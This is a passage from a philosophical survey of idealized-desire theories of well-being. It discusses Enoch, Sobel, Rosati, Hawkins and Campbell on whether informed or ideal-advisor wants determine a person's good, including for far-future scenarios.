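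David Lewis suggested a different rationale for idealizing, based on how we already justify our judgements about what is good for us. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully or try it out. A couple thinking of moving to a remote village might spend a wet week there in February, and we would trust their preference more afterwards. Perhaps a theory that gives authority to informed wants only describes this practice.

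Enoch replies that we also have to ask what best explains the practice. He thinks people ordinarily assume, perhaps falsely, that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone's attitude to them. On this view, the couple go to the village to find out whether it really would be a good place for them to live. If that is the best explanation, the practice supports the view that informed wants track value but not the view that they ground it.

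The last candidate is revisionary. A subjectivist could concede that ordinary thought assumes independent values, say that this assumption is mistaken, and propose a new way of thinking that keeps the most useful parts of the old one. Enoch accepts that his argument does not count against this move. He says that its defenders are "in better shape", without claiming that their theory succeeds. He concludes that only a revisionary theory is likely to be able to justify its idealization.

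This is a large concession, because it means Enoch's argument may not apply to the best-known theories of the kind he criticises. Brandt offered "rationally desired" as a replacement for "good", and Sobel says that Railton, Lewis and Williams proposed their theories in a similar spirit. But the revisionist still has to explain why trust in informed wants is a part of the old practice worth keeping. If people trusted informed wants only because they believed in independent values, then a person who gives up that belief seems to need a new reason for the trust.

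### Wanting the option as it really is

Sobel's main reply is that we can give a reason for informing people's wants without assuming any independent facts about value. The reason is that information and experience let a person understand accurately what an option would be like.

He compares this to a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and change the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. They can do this double-blind, without anyone knowing or caring which flavour will win. Each precaution makes sense because it gives her a more accurate impression of what eating each flavour would be like for her, and nobody has to assume that one flavour already is, or ought to be, her favourite.

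Sobel agrees that idealization helps us learn facts that already hold, but he takes these to be facts about what the options would be like, not about what is good. This answers the watch argument, because a subjectivist can deny that there are independent facts about value and still accept that there are independent facts about how pistachio tastes.

Sobel also explains why these facts should affect a want's authority. He says that a want formed in ignorance is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it, not as it is. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart wants a happy marriage that is not available. People in her position often say afterwards that they did not "really" want what they got. Sobel agrees, and thinks that subjectivists, who hold that a person's wants determine her good, should look to what she really wants. He says it would be ad hoc for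 them to give authority instead to wants that were less truly for their objects.

On this rationale, the person needs only the information that helps her understand the options. Someone can know exactly how pistachio tastes without knowing the population of Peru. Sobel points out that Lewis required only perfectly accurate powers of imagination, and Williams only the absence of false beliefs. If the aim were instead to make people as rational as possible, it would be natural to require that they know every truth. Sobel thinks a subjectivist could defend informed wants in that way too, following David Hume's view that reason's job is to discover truth and falsehood. Wants cannot be true or false, but reason has influenced them as much as it can when the person has all the facts. Sobel sets this defence aside because it does not seem to be what subjectivists had in mind.

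Sobel also denies that subjectivists have to start from actual wants. He agrees that a person's good must not be alien to her, but he does not think she must already want it. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, butter pecan suits her even if she has no desire for it now. Visitors to a city ask locals with similar tastes where to eat, and it would be odd to refuse such advice because the wants it produced would be alien. Many actual wants, such as cravings people wish they could lose, are alien to the people who have them, so counting every actual want is a poor way to connect people with their good.

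I find this part of the reply convincing, and it may be all that Sobel needs. Enoch himself says that if the motives behind these theories were neutral between actual and informed wants, the better verdicts of informed wants would be reason enough to prefer informed wants. Sobel therefore only has to show that a subjectivist is no more bound to start from actual wants than from informed ones, without proving that informed wants have a special authority.

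The ice cream test may not support informed wants in particular, though. An anonymous referee suggested to Sobel that the taster already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and the test only tells her which one that is. If so, the test gives her information about the means to something she already wants. Donald Hubin similarly says that when someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, this is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel replies that Enoch cannot use this point, because Enoch would also demand that Hubin explain why only intrinsic wants should count. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but other critics of idealization can still agree with Hubin.

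Showing that an actual desire doesn't count is also different from showing that a hypothetical one does. Sobel's account explains well why the woman's desire to marry her sweetheart does not make the marriage good for her, since what she wants is not what she would get. In the pineapple case, Sobel has never tasted the fruit and has no desire that we could discount. We can say that his indifference is not to pineapple as it really is, and so doesn't show that pineapple would do nothing for him. But it does not immediately follow that a desire he has never had makes pineapple good for him. Sobel could plausibly say that the hypothetical desire shows that pineapple suits him, but one might then think that pineapple is good for him because of how much he will enjoy it.

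### Enoch's rejoinder and other answers

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained that the problem remains. He describes his opponents as philosophers who want to build normative facts out of our responses but rarely count all our actual responses, privileging some instead. One can press this against Sobel by asking why what matters about a want should be whether it is truly for its object. Wants have other good features, and Robert Noggle gives priority to the desires a person identifies with more strongly. A man might long deeply to be reconciled with a brother he has not seen for thirty years and knows little about, and have only a faint, well-informed desire to go to Portugal. It is not obvious that the second desire is a better guide to his good. Sobel can reply that the man's longing matters only if it would survive meeting his brother, which seems right. But that makes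 accuracy necessary for a desire's authority, not sufficient, and a subjectivist might also have to consider how much the man cares.

Dale Dorsey (*Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism*, 2017) thinks that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, but not of the usual kind, which are the desires someone would have with full information or experience. Dorsey ties a person's good to what she values, not just to what she wants, and this suggests a role for idealization that requires no new facts about the options. An elderly woman might value both her independence and being close to her children, without ever having considered which matters more to her. Asking what she would value after working this out is a way of trying to be faithful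 to her own outlook, and we need not assume any independent truth about what is valuable.

Idealization of this kind seems well suited to answering Enoch, but it corrects much less than Brandt and Railton hoped to correct. Someone's values can be coherent yet rest on a wrong idea of what marriage is like. Horror at the bliss future fits with most people's other values, so making their values more coherent would probably not change it.

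Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, starts from the trouble our attitudes cause us. If we act on every desire, he writes, we may end up with ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage, which are bad by our own standards. So we learn to discount desires formed in some conditions and trust those formed in others. On his account, a perspective is ideal if adopting it most reliably avoids these problems. The chess club could likewise have a good reason to change the battery in its clock. If the clock keeps running slow and the members miss the last bus home, they may want a better clock without supposing that there is a true time at which play ought to end.

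Kauppinen's wider aim is to explain what it is for an attitude to fit its object, as admiration fits an admirable person. He thinks there are several kinds of fit because there are several kinds of problem. His example is an entertainer who dresses inventively but treats her assistants badly. A disinterested critic would endorse admiring her and an impartial spectator would not, so she is aesthetically but not morally admirable. For questions about someone's own interests, the ideal perspective is an advisor's, and it differs from person to person. Kauppinen objects that Sobel's reply covers at best one aspect of what is good for a person and cannot be extended to moral or aesthetic value.

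Kauppinen can also answer Enoch's point about our practice of justification. The couple who visit the village in February may trust their later preference because people who choose a home without seeing it often regret the choice. This explanation seems at least as good as one that appeals to independent values. The weakness of this reply is that practical problems justify only as much idealization as is needed to solve them. Kauppinen says that the same improvements, taken to the limit, define the ideal perspective, but a week in the village is usually enough to avoid a bad choice of home.

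In *Normative Reasons*, Marko Jurjako compares reasons with colours. Suppose that being red is looking red to observers of a certain kind. We can still call a tomato red when it looks grey under a sodium street lamp, because the standard is how it looks in normal daylight. So a theorist can hold that responses determine a property while giving some responses priority. Jurjako uses the analogy to defend a revisionary theory of the kind Enoch exempts. He also denies that ordinary talk about reasons commits us to independent values. He thinks it presupposes only that people can get things wrong, which both sides can explain.

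The colour analogy shows that idealizing a response can be coherent, which counts against Enoch. But people see things every day in the conditions we use for colour, and we have obvious reasons to choose those conditions, such as that observers mostly agree in daylight. Nobody has ever been in the condition of full information, so it can't be the normal condition for wanting things.

Tanyi's *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons* (2026), part of a symposium on Jurjako's 2024 book *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, connects Enoch's challenge with an argument by Derek Parfit. When we face an important decision, Parfit says, we ought to learn more about the possible outcomes so that we can form better-informed aims. He thinks this makes sense only if the outcomes have features that give us reasons to want or avoid them. Otherwise, we would have no reason to prefer informed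 aims to uninformed ones. If he is right, subjectivists who appeal to informed aims are relying on reasons whose existence they deny.

Jurjako replies that outcomes do have features that give us reasons, but only because these features would move us if we were rational. Tanyi thinks that this makes subjectivism true by definition and exposes it to another of Parfit's objections. If "you have a reason to jump off the tracks" means only that jumping would fulfil your informed desires, then the claim about reasons adds nothing to the claim about your desires. Tanyi notes that the usual reply, which Jurjako also seems to give, is that the two claims differ in meaning, though the same fact makes both true.

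In a footnote, Tanyi hints at a simpler answer to Parfit. Parfit's advice to learn more is about how to make decisions, while subjectivism is about what makes claims about reasons true. A woman deciding whether to take a job in Norway can sensibly find out about the winters there even if all that matters is what she would want, because she does not yet know what that is.

Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that Jurjako has made subjectivism too complicated, and that a simpler version without an idealized agent can solve the puzzle that leads Jurjako to idealize, namely how reasons fit into a naturalistic picture of the world. That may well be right, but without the idealized agent, subjectivism loses much of its appeal to people who worry that they want the wrong things.

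### Futures that nobody now alive will live in

Sobel's rationale is the most promising of these for a theory of what is good for one person, but he states it in terms of a person's own life. He says idealization is supposed to get right what an option would be like as part of one's life. Suppose the familiar future begins in five hundred years. It will not be part of the life of anyone alive today, except that some people may enjoy the thought that it is coming, and they will enjoy this whether or not they are right about what it will be like. If the whole point were to forecast one's own experience accurately, people would have no reason to learn how their distant descendants will live.

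Sobel's remark about wanting an option as it really is does not have this limitation. Imagine a retired teacher who leaves her savings to a fund that works towards the familiar future. She pictures very long lives as more of the years she has enjoyed most. Suppose that people over 150 lose interest in making new friends, and that the cities of the familiar future are healthy and free but rather lonely. If she would stop wanting this future once she understood it, then she wants it only as she falsely imagines it, like the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart. This is true even though the teacher will never live there. So Sobel's rationale justifies giving people accurate information about such futures before we ask what they want.

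It is much less clear that it justifies letting the resulting wants determine how good these futures are. In the ice cream test, the taster both knows what the flavour is like and is the person who will eat it. But a stranger could know perfectly how each flavour tastes to her and want her to have vanilla. Nobody would think his preference settles which flavour is best for her, however well informed it is. The teacher is in the stranger's position towards people living five hundred years from now. Her informed preference shows what she really wants for them, but they may want something else.

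A subjectivist might say that the familiar future is good for the teacher, since a desire theory requires only that what she wants happens. But Sobel notes that full-information theorists have traditionally allowed that some informed desires have nothing to do with a person's own good, which leaves room for informed self-sacrifice. The teacher's desire for people five hundred years from now to flourish seems to be one of these. Even if fulfilling it benefits her a little, the size of that benefit doesn't measure how good that future is.

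The bliss future is harder, because an accurate understanding of it has to include how the bliss feels. Suppose two people are horrified by it. One pictures something like heavy sedation, with minds too dull to know what they are missing. If he learned that the inhabitants are fully awake and feel better than he did in the best hour of his life, he might well change his mind, and Sobel's rationale explains why we should take his later attitude more seriously. The other already believes all this, but she is horrified that nobody in this future does anything or loves anyone in particular. After experiencing an hour of the bliss, she might say that it was wonderful and that she still does not want history to end that way, in which case learning how the bliss feels would not have resolved the disagreement.

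Her attitude during the hour would presumably be quite different, since she would want only for it to continue. Both attitudes come from accurate acquaintance with the bliss, so the instruction to want the option as it really is gives no reason to prefer her attitude during the hour to her attitude afterwards. This problem hardly arises in the ice cream test, because the taster's general outlook does not change with each spoonful.

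We might instead treat the people who will live in each future as the tasters. But the inhabitants of the bliss future would choose bliss, because earlier generations designed them to, and many inhabitants of the familiar future would choose to go on as they are. The ice cream test compares flavours for one person with fixed tastes, while people who shape the far future may choose the tastes as well as the flavours, and so could make any flavour win.

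Kauppinen's rationale has its own difficulty here. He justifies idealization by the problems that uncorrected attitudes cause for the people who have them, but the teacher will die long before her mistake about the familiar future could disappoint her. The mistake may still cause problems between people alive now, who have to get along despite wanting different futures. But Kauppinen assigns such problems to the moral point of view, where the ideal judge is an impartial spectator, not anyone's advisor.

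One rationale for idealizing, the natural answer to Enoch's challenge, works as well for distant futures as for near ones. People who worry that present values are mistaken hope that someone who knew more would be less likely to share the mistake. That is a good reason to consult such a person, just as wanting to know the right time is a good reason to charge a watch. But it assumes that some futures are better than others whatever an informed person would want, so her wants are only evidence of which futures are better.

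## Whether an informed self speaks for the actual person

A stranger who knows exactly how each flavour of ice cream tastes to someone still cannot settle which flavour is best for her. Ideal advisor theories seem to avoid this problem because the advisor is a version of the person whose good is in question. Connie Rosati doubts that this is enough. She argues that no single advisor could know very different lives well enough to compare them. She also argues that even if one could, the actual person might have good reason to ignore the advice, because whatever made the advisor so well informed may also have made the advisor a kind of stranger.

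### The tactless friend

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with hard choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between business and the arts. Whichever life a person chooses, she will become someone who values some of what it contains. An advisor who knew all these lives from the inside seems the right person to ask.

Rosati's case of a tactless person, which Norlin (1995) retells in a review of her article, illustrates what such knowledge requires. The tactless person, here called Ruth, freely points out her friends' faults and failures, telling one that his novel is dull and another that her new husband talks too much. If someone told Ruth that her friends minded, she would believe it and feel nothing. Her advisor has to know what all of her possible lives would be like, including one in which she is considerate,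 so the advisor has to appreciate fully how her remarks make her friends feel. A list of their complaints would not be enough, since Ruth could read it and still feel nothing. The advisor has to feel with the friends, which takes the empathy Ruth lacks. An advisor with empathy may well want Ruth to be gentler.

If Ruth learns that her advisor wants this, she can reply that the advisor wants it only because of feelings that Ruth does not share. In Norlin's comparison, a woman who hates chocolate does not have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

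Sobel's example of the pineapple he has never tried is compatible with this, although a desire he lacks does seem to bear on his good. His own palate would enjoy pineapple, and he lacks only the experience. The chocolate-hater already knows how chocolate tastes to her, and she would need a different palate to find out how it tastes to people who love it. Rosati's argument is about information that a person can take in only by acquiring new capacities. Most of the examples that make informed wants look authoritative don't involve such information. Loeb, for instance, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The desire vanishes because Loeb already cares about hanging the right man, whereas the advisor's knowledge of how Ruth's friends feel does not connect with anything Ruth cares about.

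A follower of Railton could point out that the advisor considers what to want for Ruth as she is, in her position. The advisor might want her to be tactful because her friends will otherwise stop inviting her and she will miss the company. Ruth would then have an ordinary reason to listen, much like Lonnie's reason to put down the milk. This reply works for much of the advice Ruth might receive, but it doesn't help if the advisor wants her to acquire empathy because friendship is so much richer for people who have it. People who fear they are missing something important would hope for this kind of advice.

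### Rosati's two conditions

Rosati's argument relies on internalism about a person's good, which Railton, her main opponent, also accepts. He held that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find attractive, "at least if he were rational or aware". Without this connection, he thought, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

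Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, separates this requirement from a claim about judgements. Internalism about a person's good is a claim about which things can actually be good for someone, given what she can respond to. Perhaps nobody can sincerely believe that swimming is good for her without being a little drawn to it. But she would be just as drawn to it if her belief were false, so being drawn to it doesn't show whether swimming is good for her.

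Railton's qualification, "at least if he were rational or aware", makes his requirement easy to satisfy. His own theory satisfies it automatically, because it defines a person's good by what would attract the informed version of that person. Ruth objects that a link to her informed version's motives is not yet a link to her own. If we may change a person as much as we like before asking what attracts her, the requirement excludes almost nothing, since enough brain surgery could make nearly anything attractive to her.

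Rosati developed a stricter requirement in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). She calls it two-tier internalism. As Hawkins sets it out, something can be good for a person only if it meets two conditions:

1. Under ideal conditions for judging, if she considered her actual self's situation as someone about to be in it, she would want her actual self to have the thing.
2. Under ordinary optimal conditions, she cares about what she would want for herself under those ideal conditions.

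Ordinary optimal conditions are the ones in which most of us make most of our judgements. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of strong emotion, and they do not include special insight. Norlin reports that in the 1995 article they include awareness of the available information.

Lonnie's case meets both conditions. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and clear liquids don't appeal to him, but on a calm afternoon he cares about what he would want if he knew what was wrong with his stomach. Clear liquids can therefore be good for him even while he craves milk. In Ruth's case, the advice to acquire empathy may meet the first condition and fail the second, because Ruth, sober and well rested, may not care what an empathetic version of her would want. Acquiring empathy would then not be good for her on Rosati's requirement. The requirement only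 rules things out, so it does not determine what is good for Ruth.

*On the limits of idealized values* expresses the similar thought that a person's hypothetical selves cannot tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them. Rosati's version, which appeals to caring, seems better than one that appeals to choice. Someone may care a great deal about what she would think if she knew more, without ever having chosen to care. And it would be strange if a person could make something stop being good for her by deciding to ignore her advisor.

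### Replies on behalf of the informed self

Norlin says that whether ordinary people would care about their advisors' wants is an empirical question, which he does not try to answer. Railton expected that they usually would, and he is probably right about most people on most subjects. But the same woman might care what her advisor thinks about her pension and not care what her advisor thinks about joining a convent. A definition of a person's good has to hold for everyone, so if Rosati's requirement is correct, one calm and sober person who does not care is enough to refute the definition. A defender could say that informed wants determine the good only of people who care about them, but would then need a different theory for everyone else.

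Norlin's other reply is more promising. He points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the advisor knows everything about the person's options. If "full information" meant everything the person herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might be able to accept the theory. Ruth's advisor would then know that her friends wince, and could work out that they will soon stop calling. But the advisor could not feel their embarrassment any more than Ruth could, and so would have no wants that come from a capacity Ruth lacks.

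It is hard to say what Ruth is capable of knowing. She might acquire empathy over ten years of marriage, or by nursing a sick parent. If she is capable of knowing whatever she could come to know after such changes, her advisor may have empathy, and Ruth can object as before. If she is capable of knowing only what her present capacities allow, the theory cannot imply that she is missing anything. Norlin thinks that, for people who accept that a person's good depends on that person's own point of view, the choice between full and limited information is largely a matter of working out the details. That may be true of careers and holidays, but it is not true of the bliss future, because someone limited to what human beings can feel cannot know what it would be like.

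Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to another of Rosati's objections. Rosati claims that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. People can have personal ideals that conflict with those motives. Suppose Ruth admires an aunt who could comfort anyone and wishes she were more like her, but still feels nothing when her friends wince. Beaulieu answers that we should count this ideal among Ruth's motives. Ruth's advisor will then take it into account, and the advice to become more empathetic will appeal to one of Ruth's own motives.

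This seems right about anyone who has such an ideal. But Rosati's original case was of someone unmoved by the advisor's wishes, and a Ruth who never admired her aunt would be such a person. Beaulieu also argues that the changes in motive that come with full information are beneficial, which would cover her as well, but this argument needs a standard for what counts as beneficial. The informed self would probably approve of the changes, but people often approve of the changes that made them who they are. If we ask the actual person, the change in Loeb's example counts as beneficial, since he would be glad not to have wished for the attorney's death, but Ruth would see no benefit in being upset by other people's embarrassment. A subjectivist cannot appeal to a standard that does not depend on anyone's wants.

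### Whether a person's good has to move her

One could also answer Rosati by rejecting internalism. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, concludes that five arguments that Rosati gives for internalism all fail. He agrees with her that two-tier internalism is the best way to state the idea, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

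Hedonism, the view that a person's good consists in pleasure, can conflict with two-tier internalism in this way. If a stubborn man loves hot baths and has no interest in what any hypothetical version of himself would want, hedonism implies that the baths are good for him. Two-tier internalism implies that nothing is good for him, because nothing can meet its second condition. Most of us would side with hedonism here. Rosati could reply that the man would care about his idealized wants if he understood why they matter, but this would add a third set of conditions, and the man could ask why he should care about those.

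If Sarch is right, Rosati's objection to ideal advisors loses its main premise. This would help Railton but also weaken his case, since one of the main attractions of his theory was that it kept a person's good from being alien to that person. Without some form of internalism, he has less reason to prefer informed wants to a list of things that are good for everyone, whatever their attitudes.

Hawkins offers a compromise that distinguishes the goods a person has now from the goods she could have. In one of her examples, Samia writes for a newspaper, but writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her drained, and seems to her to have no value apart from her salary. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia now. Hawkins therefore proposes that something can be good in itself for a person at a certain time only if she responds positively to it then, or has a continuing positive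 attitude towards it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would respond positively if she knew. The response can be pleasure, liking or a judgement that the thing matters.

On Hawkins's view, a future good need not attract a person in advance. Hawkins borrows from Guy Fletcher the example of Maud, an ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, the best thing for Maud would be to change her religious outlook so that she could enjoy more of her life, but descriptions of these pleasures would not tempt her at all. Hawkins adds a case that does not depend on hedonism, that of Martha, an artist whose periods of depression make her work better and close relationships impossible. A medicine would end the depression and slightly alter her personality. She would become much less creative, but she would have a wonderful life with other achievements and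 healthy relationships. Martha may know all this and still not want the medicine, especially if she can't identify with the person she would become. Hawkins does not see this as a problem, because Martha would respond positively to the new life once she had it.

Hawkins also doubts that any single set of ideal conditions could meet Rosati's requirements. The conditions would have to reveal to each person what is good for her, and she would have to care about what she would want under them. But people disagree about which conditions to trust. Maud might trust only what she would want after a month of prayer, and Martha only what she would want after a year on the medicine.

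Hawkins's requirement also has a surprising implication. If a man is so depressed that he cannot respond positively to anything, his family's loving care is not good in itself for him at that time. Hawkins accepts this. She says that treatment is still the best choice for him because of the goods he could have afterwards, and that depression is so bad partly because it cuts people off from things they would otherwise value. This seems to describe his situation better than the claim that he is benefiting from a love he cannot feel.

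On this view, Ruth's present indifference does not show that empathy would do her no good. But the view creates a new difficulty for ideal advisor theories. Ruth might follow the advice, work at it for years, and never come to see any value in the friendships she gained. Hawkins thinks we could not then believe the advice had led her to something good. A perfectly informed advisor would foresee this outcome and would probably want something else for her. But the definition of an ideal advisor does not guarantee that, so an advisor's wanting something for Ruth does not seem sufficient to make it good for her.

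### Whose caring counts in the bliss future

Even within a single life, it can be unclear whether a person's past or present concerns matter to what is good for her. Franklin-Hall describes a Ms. Bell, who takes real joy in giving her belongings to neighbours and friends. Her daughter Claire remembers how much it used to mean to her mother to keep them in the family. When Claire tries to remind her, Ms. Bell usually makes a joke and changes the subject. Franklin-Hall asks whether her former values still have any bearing on what is good for her. If Ms. Bell would now feel nothing about keeping the belongings, Hawkins's requirement implies that keeping them is no longer good in itself for her. Someone who thinks long-held values do not lose their authority so easily may disagree.

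In the bliss future, the earlier and later attitudes belong to different people, and the earlier people decide. So when we apply internalism to a future, it might require that present people could care about that future, or only that its inhabitants could.

On the first reading, the bliss future fails for many people. The woman described earlier knows that the inhabitants feel wonderful and is horrified that none of them does anything or loves anyone in particular. She is neither drunk nor distraught, so she is in ordinary optimal conditions. To know what the bliss is like, her advisor would need a capacity for pleasure that no human brain has. If this advisor ends up wanting the bliss future, the woman can reply, as Ruth did, that this is what someone with those feelings would want, and that it has no authority for her. If she does not care what such an advisor wants, the bliss future does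 not meet Rosati's second condition. The familiar future does much better, since most of us already care whether people are healthy and free.

The second reading leads to the opposite verdict if we use Hawkins's requirement. She notes that people welcome pleasure while they feel it, even when they also disapprove of it, as Maud does. The inhabitants of the bliss future would always welcome their experiences, so the requirement doesn't prevent those experiences from being good for them. The familiar future does slightly worse, since it presumably contains people who feel about their jobs as Samia does.

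Rosati's requirement is harder for the inhabitants to meet. Minds that want little besides pleasure may never consider what idealized versions of themselves would want, let alone care about it. Her requirement would then imply that nothing is good for them, not even the bliss. This is hard to accept, because infants don't care about their idealized wants either, and warmth and milk are surely good for infants. Rosati could say that her requirement applies only to persons, and that a mind that cannot wonder what is good for it is not a person. This may capture some of what disturbs people about the bliss future, but it does not show that the bliss isn't good for the minds that feel it.

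If the question is what would be good for the inhabitants, the second reading is clearly right. Railton held that a person's good must not be alien to *that person*. A man's hatred of opera is no evidence about whether opera is good for his sister. Similarly, present people who are unmoved by the bliss future cannot appeal to internalism to show that it would not be good for its inhabitants.

On the second reading, designers can make any future pass by choosing the inhabitants' tastes. Hawkins's requirement is only a necessary condition, so she need not say that every future that passes is good for its inhabitants. But the requirement does not help us choose between futures whose inhabitants have been designed to enjoy them. In her examples, the person who is now unmoved is also the person who would later benefit. Martha's new life would be a continuation of her own, so her later satisfaction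 can count against her present reluctance. When designers create new minds, the satisfaction of those minds cannot correct anyone's present reluctance in this way, because someone like the horrified woman is not failing to see a distant good of her own.

The first reading makes what counts as a good future depend on who happens to be alive beforehand. If everyone in 1300 had been like Maud, they might have been calm, sober and unable to care about the familiar future, with its many freely enjoyed pleasures. It would be absurd to conclude that the familiar future could not be good. People alive at the same time also disagree. A man enchanted by the bliss future may care about what his advisor would want, so that future would pass for him and fail for the horrified woman.

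Nobody alive has the concepts needed to care directly about the goods of the opaque future. That future could still pass Rosati's second condition on the first reading, which requires only that a person care about what her idealized self would want. She might care about this without being able to picture any of it, as a patient may want whatever treatment she would choose if she had studied medicine. But the patient expects that she would still want to be well after medical training. The person judging the opaque future has no similar assurance about the changes that would let her understand it. If these changes also gave her advisor new things to care about, her advisor might value that future for reasons that would never have moved her.

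## Whether one advisor can know very different lives

A person who cares what her informed self would want gets guidance only if that self wants something definite. Railton wondered whether his description of A+ was precise enough to ensure this. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that it is not for many of the lives open to a person, and concluded that the whole approach is unworkable. Sobel later defended informed wants against Enoch, but the two positions are compatible. One can think that a person's wants deserve more authority when she knows what her options are like, and also that nobody could know what all of them are like and still be able to compare them.

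### Three ways to learn what a life is like

The argument's first premise is that a person can judge some lives only by living them. The second is that living one life can leave her unable to judge another fairly. Suppose Ines, at nineteen, could enter an enclosed convent or open a restaurant. In the convent she would spend fifty years in near silence with the same twenty women. In the restaurant she would work until midnight among shouting cooks, lose money some years, and know many people in town. Her advisor has to know both lives well enough to want one of them for her.

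Reading memoirs by nuns and cooks might not teach the advisor what those lives are like. A writer can convey what years of silence are like only by comparing them with things the reader already knows, and the advisor may know nothing similar. She would then be like Sidgwick's champagne drinker, who foresees the effects of drinking without having "fore-felt" them.

A defender could deny that the advisor needs to feel anything. The advisor might know how often Ines would laugh in the convent, what she would dread, and whether she would want to leave in the tenth year, and judge from that. Living a life from the inside can also mislead. A heroin addict may want the next dose more than he wants to keep his children, and few of us would trust an advisor who had absorbed his craving along with his experience. This reply is reasonable, but Brandt and Railton cannot easily use it, because both required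 the facts to be vivid on the ground that people can know a fact and be unmoved by it.

Another possibility is that the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, explains why this does not give her the right experiences. Suppose that a person lives through John F. Kennedy's death in 1963 in each of their possible lives. The news would shock the advisor only the first time. In every later life she would already know about it, so she would not experience the news as the person living that life would. The same is true of falling in love for the first time, or of any experience that depends on not knowing what comes next.

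The order of the lives matters too. Suppose someone who came to each life fresh would rate the convent 7 out of 10 and the restaurant 8, but whichever life comes later loses 3 points because the earlier one has changed the person living it. Two advisors, both informed versions of Ines, live the same two lives in opposite orders.

| | Earlier life | Later life | What the advisor wants for Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
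| Advisor who starts in the convent | Convent: 7 | Restaurant: 8 − 3 = 5 | Convent |
| Advisor who starts in the restaurant | Restaurant: 8 | Convent: 7 − 3 = 4 | Restaurant |

One advisor, after fifty years of quiet, finds the kitchen unbearable and the customers' talk empty. The other is used to being busy and finds the convent dull. Both have lived both lives, remember them perfectly and reason without error, so both fit the definition of an ideal advisor. But they give Ines opposite advice.

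They disagree because the later life loses 3 points, which is more than the 1-point difference between the fresh scores. If the convent had scored only 4 when fresh, both advisors would have chosen the restaurant. In general, if the later life loses *p* points, the advisors disagree whenever *p* is greater than the difference between the fresh scores. So an advisor who lives the lives in sequence can be trusted about very unequal lives, but not about nearly equal ones. This assumes that the lives have fresh scores for the advisor to get right. Subjectivists can't simply assume that, since they think one life is better for someone than another because of what she wants.

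People who test ice cream deal with order effects by clearing the palate and varying the sequence. Campbell thinks even these tests are less reliable than they look. A flavour may do worse after mint chocolate chip than after Lima Bean Delight. By the end of thirty-one flavours the taster may have forgotten the fifth, and if she goes back to it she will be fuller than she was the first time. Still, a glass of water does most of what the testers need, whereas an advisor who had lived fifty years in a convent could clear away that experience only by forgetting it.

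Sobel therefore thinks amnesia is the most plausible way to inform the advisor. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. Campbell compares this to having a series of dreams that each seem real at the time, and recalling all of them vividly on waking. Because the advisor starts each life with no memory of the others, the order no longer matters while she is living them.

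### Trouble when the memories return

The advisor still has to judge the lives after her memories come back, and remembering a life may be very different from living it. Suppose that during night prayers in the convent she felt that nothing was missing. She now remembers that feeling, but she also remembers several lives in which she stopped believing in God, and the feeling may now seem to her a touching mistake. If so, she is judging the convent from the outside, which the amnesia was supposed to prevent. If she can instead recover the nun's outlook completely, she will presumably want the convent for as long as she has that outlook, and want something else when she recovers the outlook of another life.

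Campbell responds by simplifying the advisor's job. She ranks lives only by how satisfying they feel from the inside, and she can return to any of them as often as she likes. She compares the lives in pairs, giving two points to the more satisfying life and none to the other, or one point to each if she can't tell them apart. Suppose she can't tell X from Y or Y from Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, so the scores rank lives that she couldn't tell apart by comparing them directly.

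Campbell expects different judges to agree because he thinks the satisfaction is already in each experience and a judge only has to notice it. He says that anyone who could have Mary's experiences of eating ice cream would be as good a judge of them as Mary. This may well be right about satisfaction, but it gives an informed self no special authority over Ines, since an informed stranger would do just as well, and the advisor's wants play no part in the ranking. Campbell points out that a person's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer, and that her informed self would probably not want it for her. He offers the ranking as a measure of how good a life is to experience, which he distinguishes from well-being as a whole. It can't replace Railton's account of a person's good, because Railton wanted to know what would appeal to the person and not only what would feel good.

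Sobel also objects that the process might drive the advisor insane. A person who suddenly remembered thousands of lives, with their different spouses, religions and deaths, would probably be a poor judge. We could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but an advisor with a mind sturdy enough for this might be too unlike Ines to speak for her.

Some critics respond that Sobel has given an idealized mind the weaknesses of a human one. They argue that if the definition can grant unlimited powers of thought, it can also grant a memory that copes with any number of lives. That seems right about whether such an advisor is possible, but it doesn't tell us whether Ines should care what this advisor wants. Ruth, the tactless woman, had reason to doubt an advisor who differed from her only in empathy, and an advisor who has coped with thousands of lives differs from Ines much more.

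Sobel also worries that the advisor might think Ines better off dead. The advisor has known much better conditions than Ines ever will, and might see her life as we would see our own after an accident that left us with severe brain damage. Many of us would say now that we would rather die than live like that. But such a life may seem unbearable only in comparison with what we would have lost, so our preference need not mean that the life is bad.

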